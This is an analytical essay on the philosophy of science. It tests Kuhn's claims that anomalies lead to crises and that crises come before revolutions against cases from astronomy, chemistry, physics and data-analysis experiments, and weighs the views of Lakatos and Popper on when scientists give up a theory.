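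The result was statistically significant (P = 0.034), but the evidence is not strong. In *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau of the University of Amsterdam calculated that the data are about six times as probable if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if hypotheses make no difference. The figure falls to three if one allows in advance that hypotheses might instead help people notice it. They found it plausible that hypotheses make people miss the gorilla and hoped someone would test the idea on more people.

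Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected to the whole approach. They argued that nobody can explore data without some expectation of what might matter, and that a gorilla is as irrelevant to health data as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because real measurements do not form a picture of a gorilla, so a student who saw it had good reason to distrust every correlation in the file.

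A better criticism is that the experiment measured something narrower than blindness. The students could answer all three questions without drawing a graph, and many did not draw one. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, replied that the gorilla only served to show whether students had plotted the data. On that reading, the students with hypotheses missed the gorilla because they never plotted the data. Most of Bruner and Postman's students, by contrast, looked straight at the anomaly and misidentified it. The early users of the nitric oxide test were more like the students who drew no graph, because they had chosen a measurement that could hardly show them what was unusual about the gas.

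Felin and colleagues also mention an experiment in which 83 per cent of expert radiologists, searching lung scans for nodules, missed an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They suggest the radiologists would presumably have found it if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual.

In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) tested whether people notice an anomaly while attending to something else. They showed people scatterplots in quick succession, and in some plots the green circles formed a dinosaur. Among people asked to judge how the blue crosses slanted, 14 of 15 missed the dinosaur at one second per plot, and 11 of 18 missed it at two and a half seconds. Among people told only to watch for anything unusual, 5 of 20 missed it at the faster speed and 2 of 19 at the slower.

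The groups were small and the reports were not always reliable. At the slower speed, 5 of the 17 watchers who reported seeing the dinosaur also reported seeing a gorilla, which was not there. Still, the gap between the groups is large and supports the view that a narrow task makes people miss what lies outside it.

Expectations can also influence how people read a graph they do examine. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, asked 171 computer science students whether they expected richer people to be happier, and then showed them an invented plot in which happiness fell with wealth overall but rose with wealth within each age group. Of the 119 students who expected richer people to be happier, 42 said that the plot suggested that wealth leads to happiness, compared with 7 of the 52 who expected the opposite. The students chose their own expectations,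 so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Expectations also did not fully determine how students read the plot, since 77 of the 119 did not find what they expected.

Looking at data without a hypothesis is also risky, because people find patterns that are not there. *A Grammar of Hypotheses for Visualization, Data, and Analysis* (2022) cites studies in which people who began with a hypothesis made fewer false discoveries than people who explored freely. A reasonable way to catch real anomalies while avoiding false ones is to test a definite prediction and then spend some time looking at what the test left out.

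### One expectation can be enough

Yanai and Lercher accepted their critics' point that nobody can recognise the unexpected without knowing what is normal, but they distinguished this background knowledge from a hypothesis that someone sets out to test. Their example was an electric current that physiologists recorded in 1979 while studying the heart's natural pacemaker. Its origin seemed doubtful, and the physiologists nicknamed it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher argued that the strangeness came from the data, since the team had not set out to test any idea about the current.

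Denis Noble, one of the critics, had helped to build the theory that the recordings contradicted. *Data bias* (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, gives a different account. A model from 1975 predicted how the current would switch on and over what range of voltages, and the recordings matched it almost exactly. The physiologists also expected the current to change direction when they made the inside of the cell negative enough, but it kept growing. Many currents in living cells do this, and no one would have found it odd without the model.

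Felin and colleagues have the stronger argument. The physiologists may not have been testing the model, but they needed its prediction to be surprised. A year later Dario DiFrancesco showed that the current flowed through a different kind of channel than they had assumed, and that they had mistaken a sodium current for a potassium current. He and Noble published a replacement model in 1985, six years after the anomaly was discovered.

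The physiologists therefore noticed the anomaly with only one model and no rival, much as Hahn and Strassmann had noticed that their "radium" would not separate from barium. Both teams had an expectation definite enough to be proved wrong. A rival can make an anomaly easier to notice, just as seeing one trick card helped Bruner and Postman's students notice later ones. Feyerabend argued that in some cases, such as Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid), people cannot recognise the anomaly without a rival. But a single theory can be enough if it predicts exactly what should happen and people check whether it does.

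## What turns an anomaly into a crisis, and do crises come before revolutions?

Most of the anomalies that scientists notice never lead to a crisis. The physiologists who puzzled over the "funny" current replaced their model of it and went on with the rest of their work. Kuhn thought that an anomaly usually needs some further feature before it shakes a community's confidence in its paradigm. He described four:

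- It contradicts a basic principle of the paradigm.
- It gets in the way of something practical. Errors in Ptolemy's astronomy mattered to people who wanted to reform the calendar or cast horoscopes.
- New techniques make an old problem harder to ignore, as the balance and the collection of gases did with the weight that metals gain when roasted.
- Experts have tried for a long time to remove it and have failed.

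Kuhn assumed that there were other conditions that could turn an anomaly into a crisis, and that several usually act together. A long failure to explain an anomaly is not enough by itself, since neither the speed of sound nor Mercury's excess motion caused a crisis. Mercury's motion also concerned the law of gravitation, which is as basic as any principle in Newtonian physics. Kuhn's explanation was that neither discrepancy had apparently seemed "sufficiently fundamental", but that only describes how physicists reacted. Unless someone can judge how fundamental an anomaly is before seeing how scientists react to it, Kuhn's conditions can help a historian explain a crisis afterwards but are little use for predicting one.

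### How the ether became a problem

Kuhn's example of a challenge to basic principles comes from nineteenth-century physics. After about 1815 physicists came to accept that light is a wave, and supposed that it travels through the ether, a mechanical medium that fills space. The earth moves through space, so careful measurements should have detected its drift through the ether. Physicists built special equipment to look for the drift and found none. Augustin Fresnel, George Stokes and others explained the failure by supposing that a moving body drags some of the ether along with it. Their explanations also covered the experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the drift, and there was still no crisis.

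The crisis came in the 1890s, as physicists were accepting Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Maxwell's discussion of moving bodies had not mentioned ether drag, and his successors found it very hard to add. Without drag, the failure to detect the earth's drift through the ether became an anomaly. Physicists looked for the drift in new experiments and tried several competing ways of adding drag to the theory. Einstein published his special theory of relativity against this background in 1905.

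Maxwell's electromagnetic theory brought on one of Kuhn's three main examples of crisis, although it was not a rival to Newton's mechanics and Maxwell himself believed the two were compatible. Some of the measurements that worried physicists in the 1890s had worried almost nobody a generation earlier. They became anomalous because physicists had since accepted Maxwell's theory.

### Signs of crisis, and three ways out

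In Kuhn's account, scientists first try to resolve a stubborn anomaly with the paradigm's usual methods. When those methods fail, scientists begin to alter the theory, each in a different way and with partial success. More of the field's leading figures work on the problem, and some come to regard the anomaly as the main subject of their discipline.

Kuhn listed signs by which a historian can recognise a crisis: competing versions of the theory, a willingness to try anything, open discontent, and a turn to philosophy and to debate about fundamentals. He insisted that these signs do not depend on whether a revolution follows. His claim that crises come before revolutions could not be tested otherwise, since a historian who called a period a crisis only because a revolution came next would find a crisis before every revolution.

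Kuhn held that a crisis can end in three ways: scientists solve the problem within the old theory, they shelve it, or a new candidate for paradigm appears. Only the third can lead to a revolution. Kuhn gave no examples of the first two when he listed them, and the crises he discussed at length all ended in revolution, so his evidence cannot show how often a crisis ends without one.

The dispute over the moon's perigee may have been a crisis. Clairaut, d'Alembert and Euler were the only people working on the problem, but Kuhn allowed that a scientific community might have fewer than twenty-five members. The three had competing proposals and openly expressed discontent until Clairaut found his own mistake. If that was a crisis, experts can lose confidence in a theory because of an error that isn't in the theory.

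### Did chemists lose confidence before Lavoisier had a rival theory?

Chemistry around 1770 seems to fit Kuhn's conditions well. A few Islamic chemists had known about the weight gain of roasted metals centuries before it became a pressing problem. Early in 1772 the French Academy heard a paper that treated phlogiston as a substance with weight and analysed the weight changes it produced. Lavoisier's sealed note followed at the end of that year. Kuhn saw another source of trouble in the gases that Black, Priestley, Scheele and the English chemist Henry Cavendish were investigating. All four believed in phlogiston and none proposed replacing it, but Kuhn thought they could no longer apply the theory consistently.

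The dates of Lavoisier's work fit poorly with the claim that crisis comes first. He deposited his note less than a year after the first thorough study of weight changes, and before Priestley's publications had shown how much trouble the new gases would cause. Kuhn pointed this out himself, and conceded that a new paradigm often exists "at least in embryo" before a crisis has gone far or been openly recognised. In such cases, he wrote, a minor breakdown was enough to give someone a new way of looking at the field.

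Blumenthal (2013), in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, argues that the crisis actually came after the new theory. The argument draws on the historian Carleton Perrin, who traced how French chemists received Lavoisier's work:

- In 1774 Lavoisier published a book, the *Opuscules*, that dissented only slightly from the phlogiston theory of the German chemist Georg Stahl. It raised his standing among established chemists.
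- In 1777 he wrote that if he could explain combustion without phlogiston, Stahl's theory would be "shaken to its foundations". His colleagues became cooler towards his views, and for six years he avoided confronting them.
- In 1783 he learned what water is made of. He had expected the inflammable gas now called hydrogen to form an acid when it burned, but it forms water. The news allowed him to complete his theory, although Cavendish, who had made the discovery, believed in phlogiston.
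- In 1785 he attacked openly, in a paper that called phlogiston imaginary. Only then did French chemists feel a general sense of crisis and divide into competing camps.

Antoine Fourcroy, a younger chemist who spent a day each week experimenting with Lavoisier, later wrote that Lavoisier had been "truly alone in his opinion" from 1777 to 1785. Blumenthal also finds few of Kuhn's signs of crisis before 1783. Phlogiston's supporters voiced no open discontent with the theory's central ideas, and they did not debate fundamentals or turn to philosophy. They were also having considerable success with the theory. Scheele, for example, used it to predict whole families of unknown acids, which he then produced. Kuhn's main evidence of crisis was the number of versions of the theory in circulation, but Blumenthal cites Pyle's point that versions had been multiplying since the theory's early days.

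A defender of Kuhn can answer that scientists rarely admit to a crisis and that, on Kuhn's account, a crisis has its effects whether or not they recognise it. But the effects were missing too, since no competing school formed until 1785. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, whose defence of Kuhn prompted Blumenthal's paper, holds that the crisis was fully under way by the mid-1770s and lasted well into the 1790s. Kuhn's wording allows for a crisis this long, because he counted the battle over a new paradigm as part of how a crisis closes. On that reading, however, much of the crisis came after the rival theory.

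Blumenthal has the stronger argument about French chemists in general, but Lavoisier's own case is different. He was trying to explain why metals gain weight, a problem that other chemists recognised, and by 1772 he was convinced something was wrong with the phlogiston theory. This known anomaly was enough to start him on a rival theory. Most of his colleagues lost confidence in phlogiston only after he had finished the new theory and used it to attack the old one.

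### Was astronomy in crisis before Copernicus?

Kuhn called the state of Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus a "scandal". In Ptolemy's system a planet moves round a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle. Kuhn believed that generations of adjustments had increased the system's complexity much faster than its accuracy. He cited Copernicus's co-worker Domenico da Novara, who held that nothing so cumbersome and inaccurate could be true of nature. He also cited the preface in which Copernicus compared the work of earlier astronomers to a monster.

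Kuhn had not always put it so strongly. His earlier book on Copernicus (1957) never uses the word "crisis", as Dmitriev (2022) points out in *Copernicus contra Kuhn*. Dmitriev traces the word "scandal" to the historian A. R. Hall, who used it in 1954 for the mismatch between calculation and observation. Dmitriev also doubts that the calendar explains much, because nobody needed a sun-centred theory to reform it.

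The astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, checked Kuhn's claim against ephemerides, the tables of predicted planetary positions that astronomers of the time used. He compared the ephemerides of Johannes Stoeffler, who worked from Ptolemy's theory, and Johannes Stadius, the first person to base a major ephemeris on Copernicus's theory, with the positions that modern calculations give for the same dates.

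Ptolemaic predictions of the position of Mars were sometimes wrong by as much as 5 degrees, about ten times the width of the full moon. The Copernican tables were little better. In 1625 their error for Mars reached nearly 5 degrees, and Kepler complained about it. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared both sets of tables with his own observations, and his notebooks contain mixed results. The Copernican tables did especially well when Jupiter and Saturn met in the sky in 1583, but in December 1586 the older tables gave a clearly better position for Jupiter.

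Gingerich then looked for the growing complexity. Popular histories described epicycles piled on epicycles, and the 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave each planet between forty and sixty. Gingerich recomputed the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables and found that they used a single epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of Ptolemy's original numbers. He used them to calculate daily positions for three centuries, which agreed so closely with Stoeffler's that Stoeffler must have used the same simple version of the theory. Astronomers also had little reason to add circles, because they recorded almost no observations before 1450. For the motions in longitude of the sun, moon and planets, Gingerich counted 15 circles in Ptolemy's system and 18 in Copernicus's.

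Gingerich also read Copernicus's preface differently. In it, Copernicus complained that earlier astronomers' work was like a figure assembled from well-drawn limbs of different bodies. Astronomers who used Ptolemy's system could scale each planet's circles up or down independently of the others, whereas Copernicus's system fixes the relative sizes of all the orbits. This lack of unity was as old as Ptolemy, so if Copernicus was responding to a crisis, it had existed since about AD 150. Gingerich thought that the beauty of a unified system drew Copernicus, and that people assembled the evidence of a crisis afterwards. To explain why a Copernicus appeared in the sixteenth century, he pointed to the upheavals of the age and above all to printing, which gave Copernicus access to the Alfonsine Tables and a summary of Ptolemy.

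Two of these results would not have surprised Kuhn. He had written that Ptolemy's predictions for the planets were as good as Copernicus's, and that Copernicus's proposal was neither simpler nor more accurate. The recomputed tables are a bigger problem for his account, because they contradict his statement that astronomers' repairs had made Ptolemy's system steadily more complicated.

Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988), defends Kuhn by arguing that the large errors and extra circles in Copernicus's system are faults of that system and do not show that astronomers had been content with Ptolemy's. Copernicus may have thought that his own system had more room for improvement. The logic is sound, since astronomers could have been dissatisfied with the old system even if the new one was no better.

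Griffiths also argues that Kuhn never equated complexity with a growing number of circles, and suggests two other sources of complexity. The first is trepidation, a device that medieval astronomers had added to Ptolemy's account of precession, the slow shift of the equinoxes against the stars. The second is a competing school that used only spheres with a common centre. One of its members, Girolamo Fracastoro, needed 79 of them.

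These suggestions are less convincing. Gingerich had already granted that problems with precession spurred Copernicus's thinking, but he saw no reason why they would lead anyone to put the sun at the centre. According to Dmitriev, Kuhn's 1957 book does describe the growing complexity as the addition of new small epicycles or equivalent devices. Fracastoro's work came too late, because he revived the spheres shortly before Copernicus's death in 1543, and Copernicus had already set out the earth's motion in a manuscript written between 1510 and 1514. Griffiths also concedes that the history of astronomy Kuhn relied on does not conclusively support him. That history describes failed attempts to improve on Ptolemy that later astronomers did not use.

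Dmitriev goes too far in the other direction by arguing that Ptolemy's theory could not make inaccurate predictions, because enough epicycles can reproduce any planetary path to any accuracy. But astronomers were using one epicycle for Mars, and their predictions could be off by 5 degrees. These errors were large enough to count as an anomaly, though until the late fifteenth century hardly anyone was recording the observations that would have exposed them.

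The evidence for a crisis is stronger after Copernicus began his work. *The Copernican Revolution since Kuhn* (2021) finds that European astronomy looks like a Kuhnian crisis from Copernicus's career until Newton's death in 1727, and on this dating the crisis began with the rival theory. Even in 1650, astronomers had solid scientific reasons to prefer Tycho's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. Astronomers had to choose between several incompatible systems, so they were debating fundamentals, which is one of Kuhn's signs of a crisis.

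### Testing the claim on more cases

A few famous episodes cannot settle whether crises usually come before revolutions. To test claims of this kind more systematically, the philosopher Larry Laudan and colleagues (1986), in *Scientific Change*, broke the writings of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend, Laudan and others into short theses that historians could check. They restated the theses in a common vocabulary, replacing terms such as "paradigm" with "guiding assumptions".

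The group cited Kuhn alone for the thesis that scientists introduce new guiding assumptions only when the adequacy of the old ones is already in question. They cited Kuhn, Lakatos, Laudan and Feyerabend for the thesis that scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions unless an alternative is available. The four disagreed about much else but agreed on this, and someone who doubts that crises come before revolutions can still accept it.

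*Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan, 1988) collects the historical tests. Its cases include Galileo's support for Copernicus, Newton's rejection of a mechanical ether, and the origins of quantum theory, the subject of *Planck's Quantum Crisis and Shifts in Guiding Assumptions* (Nicholas, 1988). The editors concluded that large-scale theories of the sort Kuhn described exist and are important in the physical sciences. They found no basis for the view that anomalies are insignificant.

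That finding counts against the stronger version of Kuhn's claim about tolerance, which says that scientists do not treat anomalies as evidence against a theory at all. It does not settle whether the crisis or the rival theory comes first. The volume's most useful chapter on that question is Perrin's study of Lavoisier, from which Blumenthal took the dates of the chemists' crisis.

Tests like these depend on how the thesis is worded. For chemistry, a historian has to decide whether one man's doubts in 1772 are enough to bring a theory "into question". A thesis can also differ from the passage it summarises. Kuhn wrote that, except in Copernicus's case, the breakdown came no more than a decade or two before someone announced the new theory. The thesis that cites this page is that scientists usually switch to the new assumptions within a decade or so of recognising acute difficulties. A community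 can take much longer to accept a theory than one person takes to announce it, so a historian could refute the thesis without refuting Kuhn.

Kuhn made little use of his own scheme when he wrote history. Blumenthal notes that Kuhn's 1978 book on black-body radiation, the problem from which quantum theory began, does not use the detailed apparatus of *Structure*. When asked about this, Kuhn replied that he did not use the philosophical apparatus when doing history.

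### What crisis still explains

In 1962 Kuhn held that every acceptable change of theory requires a profound awareness of anomaly, and he called the historical evidence for this "entirely unequivocal". In all the examples he listed except Newton's theory of light and colour, he thought this awareness had lasted long enough and gone deep enough to count as a growing crisis. He retreated in the Postscript, writing that crises need only be "the usual prelude" to revolutions and that revolutions can come about in other ways, though he thought they seldom do. He added that new instruments or laws developed in one specialty can create a crisis in another, as happened with Maxwell's laws.

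Kuhn's three main examples do not support even the claim that crises usually come before revolutions. Astronomers showed little sign of a crisis before Copernicus, most French chemists lost confidence in phlogiston after Lavoisier had produced a rival theory, and physicists became troubled about the ether because they had accepted Maxwell's theory.

Kuhn's best evidence comes from people who wrote before they had a new theory to defend. Dmitriev argues that the winners usually reconstruct a crisis afterwards. Copernicus's preface may be such a reconstruction, since he wrote it to justify his book about thirty years after he first set out his theory. Einstein's remark that it had been as if the ground had gone from under him may be another, since it comes from an autobiographical essay published in 1949.

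Pauli complained in a letter that physics was too difficult for him. Less than five months later, he wrote that Heisenberg's mechanics had given him "hope and joy in life" again, although it did not yet solve the riddle. His letters show that a leading expert can despair of the existing theory before anyone has a replacement, but one man's letters cannot establish the mood of a whole profession.

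A general crisis does not seem necessary for inventing a rival theory. Kuhn observed that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always very young or new to the field, though he admitted nobody had tested this systematically. He thought they are less committed to the old rules and so see more easily that those rules no longer work. If he was right, a newcomer can begin work on a rival while everyone else is still confident in the old paradigm, as Lavoisier did.

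Crisis may do more to explain why other scientists listen. Earlier thinkers had partly anticipated all three of Kuhn's main revolutions, and he thought they were ignored because there was no crisis at the time. For example, Leibniz and others criticised Newton's idea of absolute space in the late seventeenth century, and their views died with them. But the later theories were also better developed. Kuhn himself says that these critics never connected their views to any problem in applying Newton's theory to nature. The French chemists knew about the weight gain throughout, yet they resisted Lavoisier's ideas while his theory was incomplete and began to accept it only after he had completed it. The quality of the rival theory seems to have mattered at least as much as the problems with the old one.

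Optics is a better example for Kuhn. Thomas Young published his first accounts of the wave theory of light when the crisis was barely noticeable. Within a decade, according to Kuhn, optics had become an international scandal "with no assistance from Young". A rival theory existed, but people were troubled by the growing difficulties of Newton's theory of light. Once physicists concentrated on those difficulties, they discovered more. Étienne-Louis Malus had just started work for a prize essay on double refraction, the splitting of light by certain crystals, when he discovered by accident that reflection can polarise light. Whatever its cause, a crisis can help expose a false theory in this way, because many people start working on the part that is failing.

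Kuhn gave crisis a larger role than this, calling it in the Postscript a "self-correcting mechanism" that keeps the rigidity of normal science from going unchallenged forever. A reliable safeguard would have to work even when nobody has a rival theory. Pauli's letters suggest that crisis sometimes can. Ptolemy's astronomy suggests that it can also fail for a very long time. Astronomers went on using tables that could misplace Mars by 5 degrees, and until shortly before Copernicus was born they made almost no record of the planets' actual positions.

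## Is a theory ever given up before another is ready?

Kuhn thought that a crisis loosens scientists' attachment to a failing paradigm but cannot end the paradigm by itself. He wrote in *The Response to Crisis* that scientists may lose faith in the paradigm, but they declare it invalid only if a candidate is available to replace it. He then put the point more strongly: "The decision to reject one paradigm is always simultaneously the decision to accept another." In making that decision, scientists compare both paradigms with nature and with each other.

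The stronger wording, that rejecting one theory always means accepting another, goes too far. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays roughly between the earth and the sun, so it should never look almost fully lit. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it sometimes does. But Venus circles the sun in both Tycho's system and Copernicus's, so the observation counted against Ptolemy without favouring either of the others. An astronomer could reasonably drop Ptolemy's system at once and take years to choose between the other two. The weaker wording, that a theory is rejected only when an alternative is available, is consistent with this case, because both alternatives were available before the astronomer accepted either.

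### A finding about history or a definition of research?

Kuhn supported the thesis partly with historical examples and partly by claiming that anyone who rejects a paradigm without replacing it has rejected science. He reasoned that once a science has found its first paradigm, "there is no such thing as research in the absence of any paradigm".

If the thesis is read as a definition, historical cases can neither refute nor support it. Kuhn expected it to look like a tautology to people who accepted his account of science. He compared it to the chemical law of fixed proportions, which says that a compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by weight. Before John Dalton's atomic theory, this was an experimental finding that might not hold for every compound. Afterwards, chemists made it part of the definition of a compound, so they would call a substance with varying proportions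 a mixture rather than an exception to the law.

The comparison helps Kuhn less than he hoped. Chemists later found solids, including some iron oxides, that are not mixtures but whose proportions vary, and they now count these solids as compounds. People can revise a definition that fits the facts badly, and Kuhn's definition of research fits his own history badly. He accepted that people did research on electricity before Franklin gave them a paradigm, and he wrote that research in a crisis very much resembles that earlier research. If people can do research before they have any paradigm, it is unclear why they could not do it after losing one.

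The argument is still partly right. The philosopher Harold Brown, in *The Paradigm Paradigm and Related Notions*, imagines someone who has to record every observable feature of a floor, with no guidance about what matters, and who would never finish. Brown argues that scientists likewise need accepted beliefs to know what to look for and how to interpret what they find. In 1887, for example, nobody could have understood Michelson and Morley's result as evidence that there is no ether. Their instrument depended on the wave theory of light, and physicists at the time could not make sense of that theory without an ether.

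Brown's argument shows that research needs some accepted beliefs, but not that scientists must keep a theory they have come to doubt, since they may have enough other beliefs to work with. Physicists who gave up the ether in 1887 would no longer have understood their own instrument. Giving up other theories disrupts less work, so whether a community needs a replacement may depend on how much of its work relies on the theory.

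### Lakatos and Popper

Kuhn applied his thesis to philosophy too. He did not expect historical evidence to defeat falsificationism, and he predicted that its defenders would amend it to remove the conflict. Lakatos did amend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his account of science a radical revision of Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science. This revision brought Lakatos close to Kuhn's thesis.

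Lakatos and Musgrave, in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, published the papers of a symposium on Kuhn's work. In his own essay Lakatos wrote that no experiment can falsify a theory by itself, and that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". On his definition, scientists have falsified a theory T only when they have another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

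- T′ explains what T successfully explained.
- T′ also predicts new facts that T gave no reason to expect.
- Observations have confirmed at least some of those predictions.

Lakatos's example is Einstein's theory of gravitation. He thought it better than Newton's because it explained what Newton's had explained, accounted to some extent for known anomalies such as Mercury's motion, and ruled out something physicists had taken for granted, that light travels in a straight line past a large mass. Observations during eclipses confirmed that it does not. Both theories faced known anomalies, so he did not rank them by whether they had failed a test. Lakatos concluded that people can pick out the decisive evidence from the many anomalies only with hindsight, once they have the better theory.

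Lakatos argued for this from Duhem's point that when a prediction fails, someone might still save the theory by changing an auxiliary assumption. A refutation without an alternative, he wrote, shows only "the poverty of our imagination in providing a rescue hypothesis". But scientists may also lack a rival theory because nobody has had the imagination to invent one, and Lakatos's rule gives the accepted theory the benefit of the doubt in both cases.

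Lakatos's claim is also partly a decision about words. He suggested that it might be better to call a failed prediction an "anomaly" and a falsified theory "superseded". In those terms, no theory is superseded until something better supersedes it, which is true but doesn't settle when people can know that a theory is false. Lakatos did draw a practical conclusion that Kuhn would have resisted, which was that scientists should always be trying to replace their theories and should not wait for a refutation or a crisis.

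Popper thought refutation comes first and creates a new problem, which someone then invents a theory to solve. In his 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper 1996), he repeated that nobody can prove a theory false beyond all doubt, but he thought some refutations come as close as human fallibility allows. His main example is J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, which spread the positive charge through the whole atom. Ernest Rutherford accepted the model until his students Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are small and positively charged, at very thin gold leaf. About one in twenty thousand bounced back. Rutherford later compared this to firing a fifteen-inch shell at tissue paper and having it come back and hit him.

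Rutherford published his own model, with the charge concentrated in a nucleus, in 1911, about two years after the experiment. He evidently knew that something was badly wrong before he had an alternative. Yet Popper says that Rutherford, Niels Bohr and others proposed to regard Thomson's model as falsified and to replace it with the nuclear one. In his account, the community rejected one model and adopted the other at the same time, much as Kuhn would expect. Popper also conceded that scientists usually do not accept a falsification until someone proposes a better theory. He wrote that he and Kuhn agreed almost completely on the part falsification has played in history.

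Popper can still claim that a person may have good reason to think a theory false before colleagues are willing to act on it. This is easiest to see with theories that deny that something exists or can happen. Popper's list of refutations includes the beliefs that atoms are indivisible and that nobody can turn one chemical element into another, and the theory that matter contains only protons and electrons. Carl Anderson's discovery of the positron in 1932 was enough to refute the last of these. Physicists had to be sure that they had found a new particle, but they did not need a new theory of matter to know that protons and electrons were not the only particles.

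### Doubting a theory and still using it

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "reject", which can mean to stop believing a theory, to stop using it for calculations and experiments, to start spending time on alternatives, or to stop teaching it. These need not happen at the same time. In the chapter after *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn noted that people still widely use Ptolemy's astronomy of the stars as an engineering approximation, though none of them believes it. Schools still teach Bohr's model of the atom a century after physicists replaced it.

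Scientists may not fully believe a theory even when it is new. Kuhn wrote in 1957 that a scientist must believe in a system before trusting it as a guide to the unknown. Popper objected that Bohr in 1913 and Einstein in 1916 knew they were proposing conjectures that other theories would sooner or later replace. By 1962 Kuhn was describing similar doubt late in a theory's life, writing that a scientist in a crisis goes on applying the rules of normal science although "aware that they cannot be quite right".

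The philosopher John Watkins, a contributor to Lakatos and Musgrave, overlooked this difference when he attacked what he called Kuhn's "No-Interregnum thesis". Watkins took Kuhn to mean that exactly one paradigm controls a scientist's mind at any time. If so, the first person to adopt a new paradigm must switch to it suddenly, and must also invent it suddenly, because nobody could have worked on it while committed to the old one. Watkins found this incredible, since new theories take years to develop and Duhem had traced the ancestry of Newton's inverse-square law back through Robert Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle.

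This is a good argument against the idea that scientists cannot seriously consider a rival to their paradigm. It is a much weaker argument against the replacement thesis, because someone can spend years on a rival while still using the accepted theory for everyday work, as Lavoisier did. To test the replacement thesis, one has to ask separately when scientists stopped believing a theory and when they stopped using it.

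### The old quantum theory, 1924–1925

In Bohr's 1913 model, the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus only in certain orbits, and gives off light only when it jumps from one orbit to another. According to Maxwell's theory, an electron moving in a circle should radiate constantly and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr declared that this does not happen in the permitted orbits, but he still used ordinary mechanics to calculate those orbits. The results fitted hydrogen very well. When physicists extended the method to helium, which has one more electron, they could not get the right answers.

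By 1924 several leading physicists had stopped hoping that the old quantum theory could be repaired. Max Born published a paper that year titled "On Quantum Mechanics", though no such theory existed yet. Pauli distrusted the whole picture of orbits, but early in 1925 he announced the exclusion principle, which states that no two electrons in an atom can have the same set of four quantum numbers. Physicists had developed these quantum numbers within the theory that Pauli no longer believed.

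Pauli and Born stopped believing the old theory before there was a new one, but kept using the parts that worked. They did not need a rival to know that something was wrong, because the theory's assumptions contradicted each other. A contradiction is better evidence than a failed prediction in that it can't be blamed on the instruments, though it does not show which assumption to drop.

When Heisenberg's mechanics arrived, Pauli wrote that it was "again possible to march forward". He had long had reasons to doubt the old quantum theory but had lacked a way to continue. Kuhn's thesis that scientists reject a theory only when a rival is ready is right in this case if rejecting a theory means ceasing to work with it, but false if it means ceasing to believe it.

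### The Bohr-Kramers-Slater theory

In 1924, Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory that lasted about a year. They wanted to explain how light and matter exchange energy without accepting Einstein's idea that light consists of particles, so they supposed that energy and momentum are conserved only on average over many events, not in each one.

Arthur Compton and Alfred Simon tested the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater by scattering X-rays off electrons in a cloud chamber, which makes the tracks of charged particles visible. If momentum is conserved in every collision, the direction in which the X-ray leaves fixes the direction in which the electron recoils. The theory predicted no such match in single collisions, but Compton and Simon found one. Bohr accepted by late April 1925 that the theory had failed, about three months before Heisenberg submitted his paper.

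Popper included the case in his list and wrote that the refutation led almost at once to quantum mechanics. The dates are consistent with this but do not show that the refutation caused the later development. Lakatos agreed that the theory had failed in all its new predictions. Physicists, including the theory's main author, plainly dropped it because of an experiment, although they had no newly invented theory to replace it.

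Kuhn can easily answer this, however, because his thesis covers only theories that have become paradigms, and nobody had trained on this one or built a career on it. Physicists could also go back to strict conservation of energy and momentum, which they had relied on for decades, and Einstein's particles of light already offered another explanation of the scattering. The case is good evidence that an experiment can lead scientists to abandon a proposal, but poor evidence about what they do when they have no other theory to turn to.

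### Parity conservation in 1957

Parity conservation is a harder case for Kuhn, because physicists had relied on it for about thirty years. It implies that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible and happens just as often. In the 1950s two particles puzzled physicists because they had the same mass and lifetime but decayed in ways that parity conservation did not allow for a single particle. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out in 1956 that nobody had tested the principle for the weak force, which causes these decays and the radioactive decay in which a nucleus emits an electron. They suggested several experiments to test it.

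Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues carried out one of the tests of parity conservation. They cooled radioactive cobalt almost to absolute zero and used a magnetic field to make the nuclei spin in the same direction about the same axis. Then they counted the electrons that came out in each direction along the axis. In a mirror beside the apparatus, the nuclei would appear to spin the other way, while the electrons would still fly in the same direction. If the same laws held for both versions, equal numbers of electrons would come out at each end. Wu's group found clearly more at one end. They announced the result in January 1957, a second experiment on different particles agreed with it, and most physicists quickly accepted that the weak force does not conserve parity.

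Physicists gave up parity conservation before they had settled on a theory of the weak force to put in its place. Lee and Yang had written down a general formula for beta decay that allowed parity to fail but left open by how much, and the theory that became standard took shape over the following year. Some physicists were already working on a more definite proposal about the neutrino, a particle emitted in beta decay, but their colleagues accepted Wu's result without waiting to find out whether that proposal was right.

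Kuhn could say that when physicists rejected parity conservation, they accepted another view, that the weak force distinguishes left from right. That is true, but it would make his thesis trivial, because anyone who rejects a claim accepts its denial. A denial is also not a worked-out rival theory. A better defence is that physicists gave up one principle and kept nearly everything else, including almost all of their methods. Quantum mechanics still worked, and they still assumed that the other forces conserve parity.

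The parity case therefore refutes the thesis for single principles, including important ones, but not for theories that a community could not work without. Pauli could not have dropped the old quantum theory as easily as physicists dropped parity, because in early 1925 he had no other way to describe the electrons in an atom.

### Does a rival get a hearing without a crisis?

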